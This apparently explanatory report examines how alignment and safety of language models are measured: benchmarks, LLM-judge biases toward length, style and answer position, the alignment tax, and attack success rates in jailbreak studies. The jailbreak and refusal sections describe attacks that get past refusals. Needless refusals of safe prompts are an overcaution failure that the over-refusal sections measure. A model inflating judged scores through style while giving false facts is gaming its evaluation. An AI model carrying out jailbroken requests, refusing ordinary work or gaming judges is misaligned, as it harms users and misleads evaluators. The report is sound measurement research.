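In a typical GSM8K problem (this one is invented), a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls, and the model must work out how many are left. Only the final number, 22, is scored, not the working. MATH scores competition problems the same way. Code benchmarks such as HumanEval require the model to write a short program, which is then run against tests. These scoring rules are easy to apply and objective, although a correct answer in an unexpected format can count as wrong.

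Scores of this kind respond to SFT on worked solutions and to reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards, since both train on almost exactly what the test measures. But a large mathematics dataset does not guarantee a good result. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of the Llama 3 8B base model with different post-training. The version trained on Numina-CoT, a set of 860,000 worked mathematics solutions, averaged 13.0 on mathematics tests and 5.3 on coding. The version trained on MetaMath, which has 400,000 mathematics examples, averaged 3.3 on mathematics. Meta's own general-purpose Llama 3 Instruct beat both, with 13.8 on mathematics and 18.3 on coding.

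### Checkable instructions

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program only counts the words, so an answer that names the wrong person passes if it is short enough.

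IFEval uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions, and it has four possible scores. A strict check tests the answer as written. A loose check also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, so that a model does not fail for opening with "Sure, here it is". Under either check, testers can count the prompts on which the model followed every instruction or the individual instructions it followed. The four scores for Google's PaLM 2 S ranged from 43% to 59%, so IFEval results are hard to compare across papers that do not say which score they used.

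IFEval scores seem to depend mainly on the amount and variety of SFT data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that smaller, carefully selected training sets improved knowledge and answer quality, but that training on the full dataset still gave the best IFEval results. Developers also train for IFEval more directly, and *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists preference optimization and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards among the approaches. It also lists newer tests, such as IFBench, that use more varied and complex constraints.

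### Judged conversation

Most requests to a chat model have no single right answer. The remaining benchmarks therefore use another language model, the judge, to grade the chat model's answers. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, has 80 two-turn questions. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In the standard version, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

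AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard compare answers in pairs instead. For the hypothetical Heron-8B, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Heron answers a prompt from the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500.
2. A fixed baseline model answers the same prompt. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo, and the original Arena-Hard uses an early GPT-4.
3. The judge receives the prompt and both answers, labelled A and B. Arena-Hard also tells it to write its own answer first.
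4. The judge states a preference. On AlpacaEval 2 this is a probability that Heron's answer is better, and on Arena-Hard it is a verdict on a five-point scale.
5. Since judges may favour whichever answer comes first, AlpacaEval 2 randomizes the order. Arena-Hard runs each comparison in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgements per model.
6. The tester combines the judgements into a win rate.

For AlpacaEval 2 the last step is a plain average:

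$$\text{win rate}(m,b) = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(y_m, y_b, x)\big]$$

Here $y_m$ and $y_b$ are the answers of the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$ to prompt $x$, and $f$ is the judge's probability that $y_m$ is better. If the judge gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 on four prompts, the win rate is their average, 55%. A model compared with itself scores 50%. Arena-Hard instead derives the win rate from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the judge's verdicts. Both win rates depend on the baseline and the judge, so scores from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

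The choice of prompts also affects what a benchmark rewards. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts submitted to Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They used GPT-4 Turbo to rate each prompt for qualities such as specificity, complexity and need for domain knowledge, and kept only those with high ratings. They acknowledge that this may tilt the benchmark towards technical subjects.

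Preference training affects win rates more than the other three kinds of score. This is unsurprising, because preference pairs and win rates are based on the same sort of judgement.

### Length and its correction

Language-model judges often favour longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list at the start. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

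GPT-4 Turbo also favored longer answers when used as a judge. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had it compare its own normal answers with ones it wrote when told to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The win rate against the normal answers was 22.9% for the concise answers and 64.3% for the detailed ones. An alignment method that only taught a model to write more could therefore look like a large improvement.

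To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three things:

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $q$ is the predicted probability that the tested model wins, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The single numbers $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ represent the general strength of the two models. The two answers have lengths $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference in length, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the judge. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, making a very long answer even longer adds little. The last term accounts for prompts that are harder for the baseline, with difficulty $\gamma_x$.

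The length-controlled win rate is the average of $q$ with the length term set to zero. It estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. Suppose two models are equally strong, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the tested model's answers are one standard deviation longer. The length term is then $0.8 \times \tanh(1) \approx 0.61$, which gives an uncorrected win rate of 65%. Setting the term to zero gives 50%.

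Correcting AlpacaEval for answer length narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open-weight models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that some developers had been benefiting from longer answers.

The length correction did less for other models. An older GPT-4 scored 9.4% when concise and 23.2% when detailed, and the correction only narrowed this gap from 13.8 points to 12.2. Some of the remaining gap may be fair, since a very short answer can omit something the user wanted. Arena-Hard has an optional style control that adjusts for headings, bold text and lists as well as length. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without this control, but lowered it slightly,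 from 41.7 to 39.8, when the control was applied.

### What judges reward

GPT-4 can miss factual errors when it judges answers. On the bond question, it rated Vicuna's answer above LLaMA's and described it as accurate, even though Vicuna had written that mortgage rates may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. Bond buying normally pushes mortgage rates down.

Feuer and colleagues tested whether such leniency is systematic. They ran Arena-Hard on several post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and some other models, modifying the prompt to ask the judge for an overall preference and separate ratings of correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. They then correlated each rating with the overall score across models, using four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. The average correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for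 conciseness. One 8B model ranked above GPT-4.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The same judge produced all the ratings at once and may have rated an answer's style highly because it already favoured that answer.

Feuer and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They took their top-scoring model's responses, introduced one kind of flaw into all of them, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

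| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in a sarcastic tone | 96% |

A sarcastic tone thus lowered the score about seven times as much as a major factual error. The comparison is uneven, because sarcasm affects every sentence while a single false fact leaves most of the answer correct. Even so, the false fact would usually do more harm to a user who relies on the answer, and a developer who tunes a model on this score has little incentive to remove such errors.

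In the third part of the study, Feuer and colleagues compared judged scores with results on SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. More SFT data and more varied prompts went with better results in all three groups. Adding DPO after SFT brought much smaller gains in instruction following and safety. The online abstract credits SFT, not preference training, with the greatest impact on alignment, while the final paper claims only "a large impact".

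The caution seems right, because the SFT datasets ranged from about a hundred thousand examples to several million, while the DPO stage always used the same 60,000 or so preference pairs. A larger or better preference dataset might have narrowed the gap, as Feuer and colleagues expect.

### How far to trust a judge

Judge models have improved since 2024, but research from 2026 still finds large effects of style. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models from four providers and measured style bias between 0.10 and 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. Position bias was at most 0.04. GPT-4o was close to neutral between concise and expanded answers, so the old preference for longer answers is not universal.

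Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a larger effect from answer position. The same model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first rather than second. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was only 7.0 points, so answer order alone could produce a typical published result. Running both orders largely solves this, but only about 16% of the papers in Anand's audit reported controlling the order.

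Anand's main result favours pairwise judging. When judges scored single answers from 0 to 5 on a generic scale, differences between the tested models explained less than 5% of the variation in scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval prompts. The rest came from the prompts, the judges and chance. When judges chose between two answers, differences between models explained 36%, and the judges hardly disagreed about which models were better. The pairwise test covered only 11 models, some of them far apart in ability. Without the oldest models, the 36% fell to between 17% and 20%, still well above the single-score result on those two sets of prompts.

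Other studies have measured how much a verdict depends on chance and on set-up. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that repeating a single judgement changed the outcome 13.6% of the time on average, and that repeating it several times and combining the results helped. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark answers to factual questions as right or wrong. A more detailed prompt made the judges up to 28.9 percentage points less lenient, and switching judge models shifted leniency by up to 56.1 points. Accuracy rarely changed much, and the two researchers consider judges broadly trustworthy in aggregate. Their results suggest that comparing two models under one judge is much safer than comparing scores from papers that used different judges. (The same problem affects the judging of harmful answers.)

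Model judges are weakest when they can't tell which answer is right. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. In *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging prompt chose the correct answer in 57% of difficult pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models are far better at mathematics but still judge some kinds of text poorly. *Style over Substance* (2026, unrelated to the paper by Feuer and colleagues) found near-random agreement between people and judges, including GPT-5.2, on conversations among several speakers.

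There is still a good case for using judge models, because the alternative for open-ended questions is to ask people, who are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other, and Anand found judge models more self-consistent than human experts. An Arena-Hard run cost about $20 in 2024. Li, Chiang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 98.6% between Arena-Hard's ranking of 20 models and the ranking from human votes, with style control applied to both.

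This is consistent with the results of Feuer and colleagues, who report that Arena-Hard has a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Judges predict quite well which model people will vote for, but Chatbot Arena voters may not check the facts either. A win rate is therefore reasonable evidence that users will like a model's answers but poor evidence that the answers are true.

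### Which tests 2026 papers report

Papers that compare preference methods on 7B to 9B models rely heavily on win rates. Gorbatovski and colleagues used the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and added mathematics tests for Qwen 2.5. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used a broader set of benchmarks for Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B. Four measured chat performance: Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating, which turns wins and losses into a single score. The other seven had fixed answers or rules: GPQA, GSM8K, IFEval, ARC, HellaSwag, PIQA and TruthfulQA. Developers' reports lean towards harder tests. Qwen, for example, published MMLU-Pro, GPQA, AIME and Arena-Hard v2 scores for its small models.

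Some older tests no longer separate models well. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes the original MMLU as increasingly too easy for leading models and says some of its questions are faulty. *MMLU-Pro* reports that in 2024 GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were 1% apart on MMLU and 9% apart on the harder version. MMLU still has some use for 8B models, which have more room to improve on it than leading models do, but training on its format can distort the result.

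A more serious problem with MT-Bench is that it often cannot reliably distinguish between models. Li, Chiang and colleagues compared 20 leading models of early 2024 and found that the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for 87% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, 83% on AlpacaEval 2 and only 23% on MT-Bench. Anand later collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers, and all were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably with one judge.

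The choice of suite can also change which model ranks highest. Mahadik and colleagues trained each Qwen3 model with DPO many times under different settings and ranked the results on each benchmark. For the 8B model, rankings from two chat benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.57, while rankings from two fixed-answer benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.01. They point out that the low correlation is partly to be expected, because the fixed-answer benchmarks test very different abilities. Changing the judge made little difference at 1.7B and above, where rankings from a Qwen judge and a Google judge had correlations of at least 0.90. However, the two judges could share biases that their agreement would not reveal.

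### Measuring the alignment tax

Researchers measure the tax by testing the same model before and after a stage of alignment training. Feuer and colleagues did this for three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained by SFT on a different dataset and then by DPO. Each cell below gives the scores before and after DPO.

| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
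| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

World knowledge scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points in all three cases, with a margin of error of about half a point on each score. The changes in instruction following are well within their margin of error of 3.5 points. Safety improved clearly only for Magpie. Arena-Hard scores rose by half in one case and more than doubled in the other two. A paper that reported only Arena-Hard would have shown large gains from DPO and missed the loss of world knowledge.

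The loss of knowledge is small, and it was measured with one preference dataset and one model size. Feuer and colleagues note that earlier work had found such losses only in small models, so the figure for an 8B model may overstate the loss in a larger one. Other preference methods, notably ORPO, did somewhat better than DPO in the same experiment, but none improved on the SFT model in every respect.

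For Qwen3-4B, Mahadik and colleagues found that the learning rate that scored best overall on fixed-answer tests was five times the one that scored best on chat tests. Researchers who tune DPO for win rate may therefore report a larger alignment tax than those who tune it for fixed-answer scores on the same model and data.

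## Which safety benchmarks are used, and when can their scores be compared?

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts and a rule for grading the answers, used to test whether a model avoids doing harm. A common kind counts how many harmful requests the model carries out. Others count needless refusals, prejudiced answers or false statements.

### What the benchmarks test

Four benchmarks dominate refusal testing. AdvBench, from 2023, is a list of harmful instructions, and its original scoring searched each answer for stock refusal phrases. A rambling, useless answer therefore counts as harmful if it contains none of them. StrongREJECT scores whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is. HarmBench covers behaviours that "most reasonable people would not want" from a public model, according to its developers, quoted in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). SORRY-Bench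 sorts harmful requests into 44 narrow topics.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusal | 520 harmful requests | Share answered |
| HarmBench | Refusal | 510 harmful behaviours | Share that a classifier finds the model carried out |
| StrongREJECT | Refusal | 313 harmful requests | 0 to 1 per answer |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal | 44 topics, 9,236 prompts with all variants | Share answered |
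| XSTest | Over-refusal | 250 safe prompts, 200 unsafe ones | Share of safe prompts refused |
| OR-Bench | Over-refusal | About 80,000 safe prompts, with a hard subset of about 1,000 | Share refused |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 817 questions | Share answered truthfully |
| AILuminate | 12 kinds of hazard | 24,000 prompts, half of them secret | A grade from Poor to Excellent |

These sizes are only a guide, because researchers use the same benchmark name for different sets of prompts. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), a paper on a new alignment method, uses the name StrongREJECT for the 313 plain requests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for 11,573 prompts, including versions rewritten to get past a model's refusals. It also uses only 200 HarmBench prompts, while other studies use 400.

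Bias and toxicity benchmarks test for a different kind of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews benchmarks of this kind, including ToxiGen, a large collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and HolisticBias, which puts hundreds of terms for kinds of people into ordinary sentences. Toxicity scores usually come from a classifier that detects hateful or abusive language, so they are weak evidence of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model that explained how to commit fraud in polite language would still score very well.

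TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a popular misconception. It is hard to classify as a test of either safety or capability, and Mahadik and colleagues counted it among their fixed-answer tests. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a model by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with that of reference models. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. A grade is convenient for buyers, but it is coarse for research because two 8B models with rather different rates of unsafe answers could earn the same one.

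Current models score so high on several refusal test sets that the scores no longer separate them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined results for 81 models in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. The average pass rate was between 92% and 94% on three of its test sets, including the unsafe half of XSTest, compared with 67% on HarmBench. The three easy sets may still be useful for weaker models, so a researcher comparing 7B models should check the spread of scores before discarding those sets.

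HarmBench has a different problem because its score reflects more than one tendency to refuse. If there were only one, a single number for each language model, together with each item's difficulty, would predict fairly well which items the model passes. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and predicted the remaining 20%. The best statistical model with one number per language model had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322. The error fell to 0.258 when each language model had separate numbers for plain requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text.

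The copyright items explain much of this. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends on whether it memorized the lyric in pretraining, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. Yet after Stewart and colleagues removed those items, separate numbers for the other two types still predicted slightly better than a single number. Their results come from HELM's two judge models, and HarmBench's own classifier might give a different pattern. Even so, two 8B models with equal HarmBench scores may have different weaknesses, so a comparison of PPO and DPO would be more informative if it reported the three types separately.

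### Refusal and over-refusal

A model that declines everything gets a perfect refusal score, so researchers also test for over-refusal. XSTest includes safe prompts that resemble harmful ones on the surface, such as a question about killing a computer process. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the share of harmless prompts that get a refusal or an unhelpful answer.

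Of the two hypothetical models from earlier, Heron-8B refused 94% of harmful requests and Plover-8B refused 88%. Suppose Heron also refuses 30% of XSTest's safe prompts and Plover refuses 4%, and that 10,000 requests from the public include 100 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones similar to those safe prompts. Heron would carry out 6 harmful requests and refuse 150 of the harmless ones, while Plover would carry out 12 and refuse 20. Choosing Heron means accepting 130 more needless refusals to prevent 6 harmful answers, which may be reasonable for some harms but not for others.

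This matters for judging alignment methods because almost any method can make a model more cautious, and a few hundred extra refusals in the training data might be enough. If DPO lowers the rate of harmful answers without changing over-refusal, the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If over-refusal also rises, the model may just be refusing more of whatever looks suspicious. Alignment papers now often report both kinds of test. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, for example, pairs three sets of harmful requests with XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

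Over-refusal scores are also hard to compare across benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites earlier work in which the same model refused between 13% and 58% of prompts, depending on the over-refusal benchmark. XSTest's prompts are also deliberately borderline, so a 30% over-refusal rate on XSTest does not mean that a model refuses 30% of ordinary requests.

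### What an attack success rate estimates

Refusal tests are usually scored by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that draw an answer judged harmful, so a lower score is better. An attack can be a plain harmful request or a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare ASRs that can't support the conclusions drawn from them. Their starting point is that nobody cares about the ASR for its own sake. It is an estimate of an underlying probability, which in this report's notation is

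$$\alpha = \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{Q},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,s(x,y)=1\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the full range of harmful requests that the researcher is concerned about, and $y$ is the answer of the model $\pi$ to a request $x$. The function $s$ equals 1 if the answer is truly harmful by the definition the researcher has in mind, and 0 otherwise. The researcher can observe neither $\mathcal{Q}$ nor $s$ directly. A test replaces $\mathcal{Q}$ with a list of $n$ requests and $s$ with a judge $J$, which gives

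$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference with a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. The comparison is indisputable as a description of those patients. But calling the new treatment superior is a claim about future patients, and the two percentages are evidence about their survival rates, which nobody has observed.

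That claim would not be justified if the 65% were a two-year survival rate and the 40% a three-year rate. Enrolling more patients would not help, because the two numbers would be accurate estimates of different things. The underlying quantities must be meaningful to compare, a condition Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*. Their other condition, *measurement validity*, is that each observed rate must soundly measure its own quantity. A trial would fail this second condition if the hospital recorded deaths carefully in one group but lost track of many patients in the other.

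### Rates that estimate different things

Attack success rates (ASR) are not comparable when the methods are allowed different numbers of answers per request, but such a comparison has been published. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded against Llama 2 13B Chat 89% of the time and an older method 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the older method had been allowed one final answer per request, while the new one generated 392 and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one to count.

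With that many tries, even a rare failure becomes close to certain. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 independent tries is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

The new method may really be better, but these two figures can't show it.

The same problem can arise between two models, and no general formula converts between one-try and many-try ASR. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer on each try at any request, while another always gives harmful answers to 2% of the requests and never to the rest. With one try per request, both have an expected ASR of 2%. With 50 tries, the first model's ASR is about 64% and the second's is still 2%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw something like this in the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models. The models' one-try ASR stayed near 20% under most sampling settings,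 while their ASR over 49 tries depended heavily on the setting.

Scores for reasoning models also depend on whether the judge reads the reasoning. Li, Zhen and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the written reasoning or the final answer contains harmful content. In one of their examples, Qwen3-14B discusses a dangerous request in its reasoning and then refuses it. Their rule counts this as a successful attack, while a judge that saw only the final answer would count it as a refusal. Either rule is defensible, since users of an open-weight model can read the reasoning. But an ASR for Qwen3-8B that counts harmful reasoning should not be compared with an ASR for Llama 3.1 8B based only on final answers.

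For each model and dataset, they keep the highest ASR from several test conditions, but models that can switch reasoning on and off were tested under roughly twice as many conditions as the others. The highest of ten results tends to exceed the highest of five, so the switchable models may look somewhat less safe than they would with an equal number of conditions.

### Are the requests harmful?

An attack success rate (ASR) is valid only if a safe model ought to refuse the requests used to measure it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden questions that Chu and colleagues had written from the usage policies of large AI companies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Answering either would not break the policies under any reasonable reading. Of the ten questions on political activities, Chouldechova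 and colleagues judged that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless.

Results on those questions are hard to interpret because declining a harmless question about dating apps lowers the attack success rate (ASR) just as declining a dangerous request does. Without any jailbreak, Llama 2 7B Chat had an ASR of 31% and Vicuna 7B had 52%. The models are matched in size, but some of the 21-point gap could reflect over-refusal by Llama 2 rather than greater safety.

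Even when all the requests are harmful, scores depend on where the requests come from. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with requests from two collections, using the same jailbreaks and judge for both. The model failed to refuse 42.8% of the prompts built on AdvBench and 58.1% of those built on the other collection. If separate papers had reported these figures for different models, a reader could wrongly conclude that one model was much safer.

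### When the judge makes different mistakes on each model

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. If the true rate of harmful answers is $\alpha$, the ASR will on average be

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

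Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 20% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from both. The judge wrongly flags 2% of the first model's safe answers and 12% of the second's. For 1,000 requests, the expected counts are:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Safe answers | 800 | 800 |
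| Safe answers flagged | 16 | 96 |
| Measured ASR | 19.6% | 27.6% |

The test shows an eight-point safety advantage that does not exist. Running 100,000 requests would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error. The error can also reverse a true ranking. If the second model gave harmful answers only 12% of the time, its measured ASR would be 21.4%, still higher than the first model's 19.6%. This kind of error can occur even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is 80% accurate on each of two equally safe models but reports ASRs of 46% and 60%.

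Such differences are quite likely when models are aligned with different methods, because the method can change how a model refuses. One model might refuse in a single line, and another might write a sympathetic paragraph on why the topic is dangerous. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that judges often disagreed about refusals that came with an explanation, and that judges told to look for broad ethical concerns may flag these refusals. Even a controlled comparison could therefore show a false safety difference between PPO and DPO.

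If the researcher knows the two error rates for each model, the formula can be turned around:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the second model this gives $(0.276 - 0.12)/(0.90 - 0.12) = 0.20$, the correct value. To find the error rates, people have to label a sample of each model's answers, including some that the judge marked safe. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model tested, and note that jailbreak studies rarely do this.

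### How large judge errors are in practice

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges against 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models to HarmBench requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, HarmBench's own classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's.

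These figures probably exaggerate how bad the judges are. People labelled only answers that another judge, a model fine-tuned for StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which nearly any judge gets right, and kept the confusing cases. But an ASR counts flagged answers, and people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers here (about 22%) to be harmful. The 45% accuracy is a poor estimate of accuracy in ordinary use, but the difference between the two models is good evidence that a judge's errors depend on which model it is judging.

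Bin Safi measured how much the choice of judge changes the result. Eight judges classified the same 900 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to jailbreak prompts as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Compliance means that the model gave the harmful content, and the non-refusal rate includes every answer not classified as a refusal.

| Judge | Compliance | Non-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 38.4% |
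| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 58.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 61.2% |

The three smallest dense judges found far less compliance than the rest, mainly because they classified harmful answers as evasion. Human raters put compliance at about 27% in a sample, so the higher figures are probably more accurate. Size alone does not explain the differences, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the much larger model in its family.

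A high overall agreement score can hide a judge's failure to detect compliance. In another 900 answers, from Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B found no cases of compliance, while Claude Opus 5 found 179. The small judge still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of the answers because most were obvious refusals. A university group that uses a free 8B judge to compare two 8B models could easily conclude that both are safe. Bin Safi recommends publishing the number of answers in each category, which exposes the problem at no cost, and reporting compliance and non-refusal together.

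Safety scores depend on the scoring instructions as well as the judge model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected 13 open-weight models' answers to the prompts from five benchmarks and graded each answer with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. ForbiddenQuestions' own method rated 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe, while the other four methods rated between 12% and 45% of the same answers unsafe. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when the scoring method changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. They call this difference suggestive because they tested only 13 models. It was also smaller for ordinary instruction-tuned models, the kind a size-matched comparison would normally include.

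Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. Different benchmarks ranked the 13 models in much the same order for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation for privacy was 0.29. Fraud is fairly concrete, while a question about how companies collect personal data can come from someone who wants help with spying or someone with a reasonable concern. A claim that one 8B model protects privacy better than another needs support from more than one benchmark.

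Like win rates, attack success rates (ASRs) from different papers are risky to compare, even on the same benchmark. A researcher should test both models with the same judge, the same prompts and the same number of tries. They should also check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each model by hand, because only this step can detect whether the judge makes more errors on one model than on the other.

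### Non-refusal and harm in four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) shows how changing the definition of a successful attack affects a comparison. The study tested four generations of Google's Gemma models with an automated search for prompts that get past each model's refusals. Its first version counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. The revised version of November 2026 counts an answer only if the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, labels it both non-refusing and harmful, and reports the old figure separately as the non-refusal rate.

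| Model | Non-refusal rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.9% | 12.3% |

The stricter definition cut every rate by at least half but didn't change the order. Gemma 3 is still the most vulnerable, followed by Gemma 1, Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. However, Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 are 14 points apart in non-refusal and only about two points apart in ASR, which Mitra treats as no difference. Evidently Gemma 1 gave more answers than Gemma 2 that were neither refusals nor harmful.

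Each figure is an average of three search runs, and Gemma 2's ASR ranged from 9.7% to 30.6% across them. Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, but three runs per model are too few for statistical significance under the test Mitra uses, and Mitra claims none in the revised paper. The models also range from 7 to 31 billion parameters. The results therefore provide little evidence about alignment methods, although Mitra mentions a change in the RLHF or DPO recipe as one possible reason for Gemma 3's worse results.

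The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is another weak point. In Bin Safi's study, the same model found no compliance in Gemma 3's answers, though it used a different set of categories. Mitra had a 70B model recheck 52 answers. The two judges agreed about refusal 96% of the time, but the larger one confirmed only 34 of the 46 answers that the smaller one had labeled harmful. Their agreement on harm was only slightly better than chance, perhaps partly because the smaller judge had labeled so few of the sampled answers harmless.

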